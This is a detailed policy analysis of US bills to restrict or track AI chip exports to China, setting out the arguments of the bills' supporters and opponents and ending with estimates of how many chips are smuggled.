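China hawks begin their case for the Chip Security Act with China's shortage of computing power. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) cites an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on AI policy, that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap will grow to seventeen times by 2027. It adds that Chinese technology founders have said limits on computing power hold them back more than a lack of money or engineers. Chinese laboratories therefore have a strong reason to buy smuggled chips, and FDD Action points to a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells. The group concludes that BIS cannot keep up unless technology lets chip companies detect and report diversion themselves.

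This is an argument for enforcing the existing rules, whatever they are. The Chip Security Act would not change which chips a company may sell to China, so members of Congress can consistently vote for it whether they approve of selling H200s there or want to ban them. That probably helps explain why the committee vote was unanimous, even though the two parties, and factions within each, disagree about much else on the subject.

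Some of the hawks' evidence doesn't support a location check. FDD Action also mentions the investigation into how TSMC chips ended up inside a Huawei processor, but when a factory makes chips for a Chinese designer under false pretenses, there is no American exporter who could track them. DeepSeek's Blackwells are a much better example, because a location check could have shown that they had left the country where their buyer was supposed to use them.

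Banks describes the contest in military terms. He told the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that in a war "you don't give your enemy your best weapons", according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Taken literally, that would rule out selling the enemy advanced chips, even those left over after American customers had bought all they wanted. The GAIN AI Act's right of first refusal would have allowed such sales, subject to BIS's approval, so the bill was weaker than Banks's reasoning called for. His later bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, is closer to that reasoning because it would temporarily ban sales of the most advanced chips.

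Some conservatives also complained about corporate greed. *America Should Pass the GAIN AI Act to Restrict Chip Exports*, from the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, describes American companies as addicted to Chinese profits and still trading with China as if it were the 1990s. This criticism implies that Nvidia, one of the country's most successful companies, is disloyal.

### The AI safety groups

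Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies on AI, was among the GAIN AI Act's most active supporters. In September 2025 its president, Brad Carson, and Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative economic policy think tank, wrote to Senate leaders. Their letter is mostly about supply (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). In late 2024, Nvidia's Blackwell chips were booked out for about a year ahead, and some analysts expected a shortage of advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, to last until 2028. Carson and Cass said that chips made for China used the same memory, packaging lines and other scarce parts, so each one sold there would leave less for American buyers.

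Nvidia's main defense was that there was no meaningful chip shortage. Supporters replied that, if so, the GAIN AI Act would cost the company nothing, because it could fill every American order and then sell to China as before. In an interview for the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Sen. Banks ‘Very Suspicious’ Of Nvidia Opposition To Bill Restricting Chip Sales*, Banks argued more simply that the bill was common sense, so Nvidia's expensive lobbying against it made him suspicious.

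The argument is good, but it proves less than Carson and Cass thought. Nvidia could have had plenty of chips and still had reasons to object. It would still have faced the waiting period and the certification, and the September text, which was before the Senate when they wrote, left "backlog" undefined. The argument fits the November text better because its definition is narrower.

The September text placed no restrictions on exports to most close allies, but buyers in partner countries such as the United Arab Emirates would have needed a licence. Carson and Cass therefore also went too far when they wrote that the bill placed no restrictions on exports to partners and allies. Banks made a similar promise in Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Jim Banks’ AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (2025).

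The letter's case for a longer American lead is based on innovation and national security. It does not include the argument that a longer lead would give researchers time to make AI safe. Nvidia had compared the GAIN AI Act to a Biden-era rule that the company dismissed as "doomer science fiction", but the letter does not mention AI escaping human control.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a nonprofit best known for a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, wrote about the Chip Security Act in similar terms. Its *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* compares selling chips to China with selling it F-35 fighters. The group puts the US share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent, and expects that lead to grow into a wider economic advantage. It cites the Chinese military, the surveillance of Uyghurs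 and smuggling to Russia and Iran as reasons to trace chips. The paper does not mention using the lead to make AI safer either.

To show that China's military uses American chips, the fund cites a US company that pleaded guilty and paid $140 million because its "chip software" had powered simulations of hypersonic missiles. The example is weaker than it looks because a location check on chips would not have detected the unlawful sale of software.

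In *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to critics, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks would spare BIS a choice it now faces. BIS can refuse shipments to countries where smuggling is likely, which pushes honest buyers there toward Chinese suppliers, or it can approve them and accept that some chips will go on to China. With location checks, the fund argues, BIS could approve more sales because it would find out when chips went missing. That is plausible for a country like Malaysia, where the main worry is what happens after delivery. But the bill would not require BIS to approve more sales, so whether exporters gain any depends on how officials use their discretion.

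The same reply says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes says that nobody may read the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing. This usefully limits what the act would require, but a company could still choose to add a kill switch. The fund's claim about who would hold the data is better supported. Companies would run the checks and notify the government if something went wrong, and officials would have no live feed of every chip's location.

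ARI also publicized the hawks' arguments. MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act* announced a letter from former officials and other security experts after a week of trade talks in which Trump discussed chip sales with China's leader, Xi Jinping.

### Cloud companies and tracking firms

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft publicly supported the GAIN AI Act and that officials at Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff they supported it too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also supported the bill, the newspaper reported, while Meta and Google had taken no position. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report, and Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic did not immediately answer its questions, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports*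 (2025).

This was a change from the previous month, when Transformer found that none of the leading AI companies had made a formal public statement on the bill. Chris MacKenzie of ARI thought the companies feared Nvidia, which could move a critic "to the back of the line" for chips. Some people suspected that Anthropic could risk annoying Nvidia because it also used chips designed by Amazon and Google. But dependence on Nvidia can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft, one of Nvidia's biggest customers, spoke up, while Google, which had its own chips, did not.

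The companies stood to gain a better supply of chips, since they buy them in enormous numbers and would have come before every Chinese buyer. They would also have benefited from the licence exemption for "trusted" American companies, which Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic favored, according to investingLive (2025). The exemption would have helped a cloud company with data centers abroad even without a chip shortage.

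The cloud companies' support is in tension with the sponsors' talk of small businesses. The GAIN AI Act would have put a startup ahead of Alibaba but not ahead of Microsoft, because the seller could choose among American buyers and could have served the startup last. The startup would still have had some leverage, because its late order could block a sale to China. Nvidia might have found it cheaper to fill that order quickly than to hold up a large export.

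The Chip Security Act's legal requirements would create customers for its commercial supporters. In June 2026 six technology-tracking firms endorsed the act, according to OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026). GeoComply had already made its case in February, in a paper with the American Security Fund, an advocacy group. GeoComply expects location checks to become the main way of complying with the act, even though exporters could choose physical inspections instead. These companies' technical claims may still be right, but the companies have a commercial interest in making them.

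GeoComply also cites a precedent from financial sanctions. The US Treasury requires online banks and cryptocurrency exchanges to know where their users are, to avoid serving people in sanctioned countries, and American authorities have imposed billions of dollars in fines for violations. The comparison shows that the US government is willing to make companies check locations. It is weaker evidence that the checks would work on chips, because a smuggled chip can keep working without ever connecting to the company that sold it, while a bank's online customers have to connect to its website, where the bank can refuse them service.

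The company also argues that tracking still matters even though Washington now allows some H200 sales to China. It says those approvals exclude military users and state-owned enterprises, and that Blackwell chips remain off limits. Smugglers would therefore turn to the newest chips, which Chinese buyers cannot get legally.

### A market-minded think tank and a critic of big technology companies

The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, supports the Chip Security Act because it wants American AI systems used all over the world. Its paper *The Chip Security Act* (2025) calls the bill essential to "aggressive diffusion" of American technology, because exporters and officials could be confident that chips were reaching their intended buyers. This is a stronger version of Cotton's argument about expanding access, and it appeals to free traders because it offers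 an alternative to blocking sales to whole regions.

The foundation is also more open than most supporters about the technology's limits. It concedes that smugglers could deceive a check based on software or firmware more easily than one designed into the hardware. But it argues that tamper-proof hardware would probably need much more research and development, and that a smuggler equipping a large data center would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. It also recommends the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected in smuggling cases and might reveal chips that no software could find.

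Warren's argument for the GAIN AI Act is that American buyers wait too long for chips and that small firms suffer as a result. Although she has long campaigned against monopolies, her statements on the act do not accuse Nvidia of abusing its market power. At a June 2026 hearing she complained that technology giants were "concentrating ownership over powerful technologies" (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), but she was talking about AI policy in general. The act would have required Nvidia to put American customers first without limiting its prices or reducing its dominance.

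Warren gave different reasons for supporting other bills. When she signed on to the Chip Security Act, she called it a "commonsense fix" for smuggling in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Joins Cotton on Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced AI Chips*. She supported the AI OVERWATCH Act by arguing that China copies the technology it imports and then drives American companies out of business. This is a protectionist argument about jobs and industry, and it would apply even if there were enough chips for everyone.

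### What "America First" covered

Nearly all these supporters agreed that China should not get the best American chips covertly, and most wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI. They disagreed about legal exports. The Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund promised more exports to trusted countries. Carson and Cass asked for fewer sales to China while chips were scarce, and said exports could go ahead when they did no harm at home. Warren eventually opposed all sales of advanced chips to China.

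Most of these arguments could fit under the phrase "America First". Banks and Moolenaar both used it for the GAIN AI Act, as did Carson, a former Democratic congressman, in his letter with Cass. Brian McGrail, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, described the bill to Transformer as "America First, for AI". Hawks took the phrase to mean beating China, but for cloud companies and the small businesses Warren cited, it could mean a better place in the queue for chips. The opening of the September House text had similarly broad appeal, with a line that small businesses, startups and universities should be in the best position to innovate.

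The slogan also obscured a gap in the reasoning. If chips are scarce, one sold to a German company is as unavailable to an American startup as one sold to a Chinese company. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Transformer that every chip Nvidia might have sold to China would have come at the expense of "customers elsewhere", which includes many customers outside the United States. Scarcity alone would justify putting Americans ahead of all foreign buyers, and hostility toward China alone would justify refusing to sell to it, so the sponsors needed both arguments for a bill that let China buy chips, but only after Americans had been served.

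The White House opposed the GAIN AI Act, and the phrase also let Republicans present themselves as carrying out Trump's program while voting against his staff's wishes. Supporters of the Chip Security Act likewise appealed to Trump's program, often citing his AI Action Plan, which tells the government to explore location verification. The right was divided on AI. On Steve Bannon's show *War Room* in January 2026, the reporter Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell counted four coalitions competing for Trump's attention (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). One, around the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, wanted faster AI development, and the other three had united against it.

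By 2026 the hawks had taken up the argument about supply. FDD Action (2026) said in April that American orders should come before Chinese ones, and noted that the AI OVERWATCH Act would make Commerce certify that exports to adversaries did not reduce the chips available to American customers. Banks, Warren and Cotton, from the GAIN AI Act's original group, also backed this bill, but Schumer, McCormick and Coons were not among the first cosponsors listed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). The newcomers were Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and two Democrats, Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada and Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire. Cortez Masto compared the damage AI could do to that of conventional weapons, while Shaheen spoke about jobs as well as China's military.

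### Too slow, and too easy to fool?

People who want chips tracked have good reason to be disappointed with the Chip Security Act. The version the House committee approved would give Commerce a year to impose the first requirement and would let it accept periodic audits instead of electronic checks. Laiba Rehman objects that buyers can prepare for announced visits, and a report from The Information, a technology news site, cited by GeoComply, seems to strengthen that objection. According to the report, DeepSeek used chips that were first installed in data centers outside China. Server companies inspected the sites and found nothing wrong, and the equipment was then dismantled and shipped to China.

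An inspection shows only where the chips are that day. If auditors come every six months on a date the owner knows, an owner who ships the chips out the morning after a visit has almost six months before the next inspection, which is long enough to train a model. If the chips had to respond to a server every day, missed responses would trigger an inquiry within days or weeks, depending on how long the rules gave the owner to repair a fault.

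The Center for AI Safety Action Fund defends the audits by pointing to "air-gapped" data centers, which operators disconnect from outside networks for security. A chip there can't reply to a server, so accepting only electronic checks would exclude some legitimate buyers. The fund also mentions an option for companies headquartered in the United States to certify chips they keep under their own secure control, which would suit American cloud providers with data centers abroad. These are reasons to allow exceptions, but they don't explain why a buyer with an internet-connected data center should be able to choose an audit. Commerce could make electronic checks the default and reserve inspections for isolated sites.

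The bill's sponsors also seemed concerned about speed. In March 2026, after prosecutors had charged employees of the server maker Super Micro in a smuggling case, Cotton and Huizenga asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to start applying parts of their bill before Congress passed it. They admitted in *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026) that export enforcement was difficult and that "no tool is foolproof". In making the request, they assumed that Commerce could begin under its existing powers. If it can, the department's willingness to act matters as much as the deadline in the bill.

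Supporters say the technology itself need not take a year. The Foundation for American Innovation thinks Nvidia could add location checks with an ordinary firmware update, which might also reach chips already abroad. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund criticizes trade associations that want more testing first. It says they oppose using the checks widely, then complain that nobody has shown they work at that scale. It called a further feasibility study a delaying tactic.

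Huizenga nevertheless proposed more study in June 2026. The amendment he filed to the defense bill would have Commerce consult outside experts on whether the mechanisms were effective and could work at scale, and report to Congress within 210 days of enactment (House Rules Committee, 2026).

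## The case against: Nvidia, the chip industry and the White House

Some opponents rejected the purpose of the two bills. They wanted China to buy American chips, or thought the government shouldn't choose a chipmaker's customers. Others objected mainly to the wording, and the sponsors met many of their complaints. Nvidia and the White House also didn't want Congress to take licensing decisions away from the executive. This objection was harder to resolve by redrafting, because some sponsors wanted Congress to take those decisions away.

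### Nvidia on its American customers

Nvidia argued that the GAIN AI Act tried to solve a problem that did not exist. Technology Magazine's *Why is Nvidia Opposing the GAIN AI Act?* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company would "never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world". Nvidia also argued that the bill would restrict competition worldwide in any industry that uses "mainstream computing chips".

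The argument assumes that the supply of chips isn't fixed. Nvidia designs its chips and orders them from manufacturers well in advance, in quantities based on expected sales. If it expects Chinese orders, it can try to have more made. The extra chips then don't come out of an American customer's share, and the profit helps pay for the next design. Nvidia also said, in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction': Nvidia blasts proposed US bill* (2025), that its foreign sales expand the market for many other American businesses.

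Brad Carson had argued that each chip made for China left less for Americans. He and Nvidia disagreed about whether production could grow. Carson is right if a shortage of memory or packaging limits the total, and Nvidia is right if suppliers can expand to meet a bigger order. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took Nvidia's side in July 2025. He said the country had more than enough chips for its plans over the next couple of years, according to CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, a critique by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell.

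The complaint about competition is strongest against the draft that Tom's Hardware described, which included the promise that foreign buyers would not compete with Americans outside their home market. That promise would have restricted competition in every industry that uses such chips.

Some of the alarm came from a misreading of the September amendment. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia would be unable to sell the H100, or anything more advanced, outside the United States, but the amendment's line about denying licences for such sales was not binding.

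### A second Diffusion Rule?

Nvidia also compared the GAIN AI Act to the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, days before it left office. The rule let a small group of close allies buy AI chips fairly freely, set tight limits for most other countries, and barred China and Russia from buying them. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply.

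The comparison was partly fair for the September text, which would have brought back much of the paperwork by requiring licences for most of the world. But the GAIN AI Act never limited how many chips a country could buy, and the October revision dropped most of the new licensing.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, kept making the comparison anyway. In Washington in December 2025, he said the act would harm the country more than the Diffusion Rule, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. His claim is hard to defend for the world as a whole, given the November bills. It makes more sense if he was thinking of China, where Nvidia could sell the H20 without a licence under Biden and might have lost those sales under the backlog rule.

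### The charge against the "doomers"

Nvidia blamed the bill on "pundits feeding fake news to Congress about chip supply" and talked about "doomers", Silicon Valley slang for people who think AI could destroy humanity. *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*, a New York Times report from September 2025, described a lobbying campaign that presented rules proposed by Republicans as left-wing paranoia. The campaign shocked the Republicans who supported the rules.

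Opponents of the bills charge that some AI safety advocates want to slow AI down everywhere and see restricting chips as one way to do it. Few Republican senators would vote for a slowdown, they say, so the advocates talk about the Chinese military and about startups waiting for chips.

Part of this was public well before the bills. In 2023, Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* reported that some new policy groups wanted limits on advanced AI models or tighter controls on chip exports to China. Some had money from the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has spent heavily on AI safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation was one of the new groups, but its cofounder Eric Gastfriend said he was funding it himself.

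The most specific evidence concerns Senator Banks's office. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found that Banks had hosted a fellow from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, gave the institute its first $2.9 million, and a related foundation, Good Ventures, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. While the fellow was there, Banks's staff worked with Warren's on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. Another Horizon fellow did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which later approved the Chip Security Act.

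Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether its fellow had helped shape the GAIN AI Act. Horizon said it takes no policy positions and that the host office directs each fellow's work. A person close to Horizon said some fellows were skeptical of export controls or of effective altruism. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still saw a conflict of interest when a fellow works on policies that matter to the fellowship's funders.

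Stretton's worry is reasonable, and it would apply equally to a fellow funded by Nvidia. But all this shows only that people funded by safety-minded donors were present, not that they wrote the bill or hid its purpose from Banks. Banks had his own reasons. Asked about the bill on Steve Bannon's podcast, he said there was nothing more "America First" than keeping American chips from enemies who would use them against the country. Carson answered with his argument about supply. Neither man really addressed the question of motive, but they didn't need to in order to judge the bill, because whether Americans were waiting for chips didn't depend on what Carson thought about the end of the world.

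The charge does explain why the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, oddly, does not mention AI safety in its case for the Chip Security Act. Perhaps the group left out its main reason because that reason would not persuade Congress. It could also have both concerns, since someone who fears powerful AI has an obvious reason to fear it in the hands of the Chinese military.

In January 2026 the same accusation returned in a cruder form, against the AI OVERWATCH Act. About a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill on X within roughly a day. Laura Loomer wrote that its public support came largely from "Never-Trumpers", former Biden staff and Democratic AI executives such as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, from the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, reports that two of the posts contained the same typing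 error, a lowercase L in place of the I in "AI", which suggests that both were copied from a common text. Model Republic found no proof that anyone had paid for the posts, and Nvidia did not respond to its questions.

One influencer falsely said that "degenerate Democrats" had sponsored the bill. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, had introduced it, and every cosponsor at that point was also a Republican. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) shows Huang still warning policymakers against "science fiction" fears in July 2026, though by then he was talking about AI policy in general and implicitly criticizing other technology executives.

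### The chip industry on location checks

The Chip Security Act drew a more technical response. On March 3, 2026, John Neuffer issued the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). He wrote that the association's members opposed smuggling but could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He also called the features complex and costly and warned that a rushed law would undermine foreign trust in American chips and the government's efforts to export American AI technology.

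Testing matters because a method that works on a few servers in a laboratory can cause trouble when exporters apply it to every chip they sell abroad. If they check a million chips once a day and one check in ten thousand fails by mistake, somebody has to investigate 100 false alarms every day. In 2025, trade associations asked for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that develops technical standards, to review the methods before Congress required any of them.

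The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 23 days after Neuffer's statement met some of his points.

| Objection | The committee's text | What was left of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested the mechanisms enough | Asks only for "feasible and appropriate" techniques, and only as far as practicable | No trial has to come first |
| The law would dictate features on the chip | Accepts periodic audits or inventories | Commerce could still choose an on-chip method |
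| The features are complex and costly | Allows a year instead of 180 days | The bill does not cap the cost |
| Foreign buyers will lose trust | Lets Commerce decide whether to require further mechanisms | Buyers may fear what Commerce decides |

The phrase "on-chip mechanisms" was never quite accurate, because even the May 2025 text allowed software or a physical measure. The word "blanket" also overstates the mandate's breadth. CSIS noted that supporters told critics they had only ever meant chips for AI data centers, not those in gaming computers. False alarms would also be less of a burden under the committee's text, which gives exporters a reasonable time to check or repair a mechanism before they must report.

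Neuffer gave no figure for the cost. If the Foundation for American Innovation is right that a firmware update would be enough, the cost per chip should be small compared with the chip's price, which is often tens of thousands of dollars. Hardware changes would cost much more, as would staff to follow up failed checks at hundreds of sites. Audits need no new engineering, but somebody would have to pay the auditors, probably every year.

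In their March letter to Lutnick, Senator Cotton and Huizenga argued that the tricks smugglers had already used to hide chips showed the need for more modern methods. This is a fair reply to anyone who would wait for a flawless tool, but it doesn't help much in telling a tool that catches most smugglers from one that mostly bothers honest customers.

### Would foreign customers go elsewhere?

Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a technology trade group, made the commercial argument more fully in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. He accepts that a company may have good commercial reasons to verify where its chips are, but he worries that foreign buyers would see a government mandate as American control over their computers. Some friendly governments have already banned official use of certain American software or are looking for open-source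 replacements. Flynn predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their chips as "tracking-free".

Flynn calls the allies' suspicions unfounded, but his argument doesn't depend on their being true, because a ministry that wrongly believes Washington can watch its data center may still buy from Huawei. His best example is "workload verification", one of the methods Commerce would have to study. A foreign bank or health service might agree to reveal where its chips are but not what it runs on them. Congress could remove much of this worry by deleting workload verification from the study, without weakening the location check.

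Supporters expected the opposite effect on sales. The six tracking companies that endorsed the bill in June 2026 told congressional leaders that it would bring faster export approvals and larger deals, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They and Flynn may be thinking of different customers. A buyer in Malaysia who struggles to get a licence might welcome a check that reassures BIS, while a buyer in Germany who can already get chips would be tracked without gaining anything. Neither side offered a customer survey or sales data.

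Flynn would rather give BIS more money and staff, and hardly anyone disputes that the bureau is short of both. But location checks would help the added inspectors decide where to go first, by showing which servers have stopped responding.

### Sacks and the American technology stack

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said in remarks that CSIS quotes that officials should ask whether each proposed control helps the American "tech stack" dominate the world. He used the term for chips and the cloud services, AI models and other products that people build on them. If a developing country equips its data centers with Nvidia chips, its engineers learn Nvidia's software and its next order will probably be American too. Sacks feared that in five years poorer countries would instead be running DeepSeek's models on Huawei's machines.

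Delay therefore worried him as much as prohibition, because he thought Huawei would be filling orders while American companies were still doing paperwork. He believed the Biden administration had required so much paperwork because it assumed China could not make enough chips to export any, an assumption he considered out of date.

In September 2025 Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop the GAIN AI Act from the defense bill, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration worried that the act would hinder its plan to flood world markets with American technology and conflict with recent deals to sell chips to China.

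The first concern was a good argument against the September text, because many buyers in Asia and the Gulf could choose between Nvidia and Huawei. It was a poor argument against the November bills, and from then on the dispute was mostly about China itself.

The administration argued that selling advanced chips to China would discourage Huawei and other Chinese companies from redoubling their efforts to catch up. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called this a "fantasy", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. Huang repeated the administration's argument in written remarks to members of Congress in December 2026, saying that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, though he accepted that national security requires some limits on what Nvidia can sell. On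 an earnings call the year before, he had said that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad", ABC News reported.

Huang has a point about customers. If Alibaba can't buy from Nvidia, it has to buy from Huawei, which then gains revenue and a demanding client who reports every fault. But David Feith, who worked on technology and national security at the National Security Council, thinks Huang and Sacks are using the wrong measure of success. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026) accepts that America should want its stack to win worldwide, but argues that selling chips in China could work against that. Chinese companies would use the chips to train better models and build stronger cloud services, and then sell these in third countries. Nvidia's sales would therefore create competition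 for Microsoft and Amazon, which may also help explain why cloud companies and chipmakers disagreed about the GAIN AI Act.

Feith also observes that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American export controls to provoke it. These examples show that Beijing pursues self-reliance even without controls, but they don't rule out Huang's claim that controls affect how fast China gets there.

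Other critics questioned Nvidia's motives. Gregory Allen told The Wire China that Nvidia was trying to "scare U.S. policymakers" with Huawei, and that having a lot of chips is not the same as being competitive. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, skipped a meeting with Huang in December 2025 because he didn't think Huang was an objective source on selling chips to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*. Nvidia does have a large financial interest, since its AI chip sales to China could reach $50 billion over the following year, according to the New York Times report. That interest is a good reason to check Huang's claims about Huawei, but it doesn't show that they are false.

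Sacks's argument is much weaker against the Chip Security Act, which would not block any lawful sale. A 2025 House redraft of the bill opened with a version of his goal, that technology developed in the United States should be the foundation of the global AI ecosystem.

### Protectionism

Free-market critics thought the GAIN AI Act was the wrong kind of law. Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* points out that existing controls already kept the most powerful chips out of China, so the new restrictions would fall mainly on weaker ones. In his CSIS critique, Howell similarly argues that Washington created chip controls to keep the best technology from China, whereas the GAIN AI Act would have used them to ration less advanced chips in favor of American buyers.

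The GAIN AI Act's right of first refusal for Americans is protectionist in the plain sense of the word. Banks and Warren, its sponsors, advertised that as good policy, and Reason disagreed. Howell overstates slightly when he calls these chips "not otherwise restricted" for Chinese users, because by then even the H20 needed a licence. But he is right that the bill treated a chip as too valuable to export while an American was waiting for it and as fit for a Chinese company once nobody was, which is hard to describe as a judgment about military danger.

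Reason went beyond the White House's objections by grouping the bill with several of the Trump administration's own actions in August 2025, including secret tracking devices in some chip shipments, a 15 percent cut of sales revenue in return for export licences, and a 10 percent government stake in the chipmaker Intel. A consistent free-marketeer would see all of these as the state meddling in private business. Sacks could not easily have made that argument, because it also applies to the administration's own actions.

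Reason's statistics are weaker than its argument from principle. It cites a 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that export controls had cut the market value of the affected American suppliers by $130 billion within 20 days. The figure is a useful measure of investors' expectations, but it concerns controls that banned sales, and the GAIN AI Act would have banned them only while American buyers were waiting for chips. Reason also mentions that the American share of world chipmaking capacity fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 10 percent in 2022. The first broad chip controls on China date from October 2022, so they can't have caused that decline.

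Brookings expects a right of first refusal for American buyers to push down prices for American chips around the world. A Chinese buyer negotiating a large order with Nvidia spends time and money working out what the chips are worth. If an American buyer can then take the deal on the same terms, the Chinese buyer has done that work for somebody else. Knowing this, it will offer less or go to a supplier that can promise to deliver. Keeping the price and the customer's name secret, as the November Senate bill allowed, would not have solved this, because the Chinese buyer could still lose the deal.

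Howell also worries that, in the longer term, chipmakers that lose foreign revenue will have less to spend on research, and that foreign manufacturers may start "designing out" American parts so that their products fall outside American rules. If enough of them did, Washington would have less control than before. His claim that the extra paperwork could also delay deliveries to Americans is less convincing, because a domestic sale needs no export licence and an American who wanted a chip during the waiting period would have had priority.

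In his 2025 letter, Neuffer raised a practical version of the same concern, that the act would interfere with routine transfers inside a company. Under the September text, an American chipmaker could have needed a licence to send samples to its own engineers in India. The later bills removed that requirement for most of the world, but shipments to an office in China would still have needed a licence.

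### Who should decide?

Huang also objected to the AI OVERWATCH Act over who should enforce export controls. In January 2026 he said that Congress had given export control to the Commerce Department "for good reason" and that one part of the government enforcing the law was plenty, according to Model Republic. The influencers went further and accused Congress of stripping Trump of his powers as commander in chief, and Sacks replied "Correct" to one of their posts.

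Opponents have a serious argument for leaving export decisions to the executive branch. Chips change every year, and officials can rewrite a rule much faster than Congress can pass a law. A president who controls the licences can also offer them to China in exchange for something else, or threaten to withhold them. He loses that leverage if a statute has already decided whether they are granted.

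The constitutional version of the argument is weak, since the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations, and presidents control exports under laws that Congress passed. Model Republic notes that the AI OVERWATCH Act follows the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, which people do not generally think took away a president's foreign policy powers.

Supporters of the bills answered the point about bargaining by arguing that some controls should not be negotiable. As an example, Feith told the Senate about a 2025 Commerce Department rule that would have extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business they owned at least half of. The administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate. Feith saw this as reopening a basic route around the controls, though a diplomat might consider it a sensible trade. The disagreement is about whether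 to trust this president, or any president, to know which controls matter most.

The bills differ in how much power they would take from the executive. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say over chips such as the H200, which the administration had just made easier to export, according to Lawfare. The GAIN AI Act would have removed some of the executive's discretion by requiring BIS to refuse a licence whenever the seller's certification was missing. The Chip Security Act would take away almost none, because Commerce would keep its discretion over verification methods and licences.

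Neuffer also complained in 2025 that the GAIN AI Act's sponsors had added it to the defense bill outside the normal process of committee review. He had good reason to complain, because several of the drafting problems he listed were ones that committee review is meant to catch, and the sponsors fixed them only after the Senate had passed its text. In November 2026, as negotiators worked on the next defense bill, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, called for a bill that would not harm the AI chip industry.

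By then the complaint about process applied less to the Chip Security Act, because the House Foreign Affairs Committee had spent months on the bill, rewritten it and approved it with no votes against. The Senate had done less, and in June Feith was still speaking to the Banking Committee about the bill as one its members might or might not take up.

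## How many chips are smuggled to China

Published estimates of AI chip smuggling to China range from roughly a few thousand chips a year to roughly a third of the country's AI computing. The burden of tracking every exported chip is much easier to defend if the true figure is near the top of that range. Courts have so far confirmed only a tiny part of the total.

### How researchers estimate smuggling

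*AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that smuggling was limited but might grow. In June 2025, a month after Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concluded that it had grown a great deal. Its report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

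The CNAS researchers drew on reports of large-scale smuggling from six news outlets. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but the researchers called this data patchy and probably unreliable. They then simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company in a third country, buy chips in bulk and send some of them on to China.

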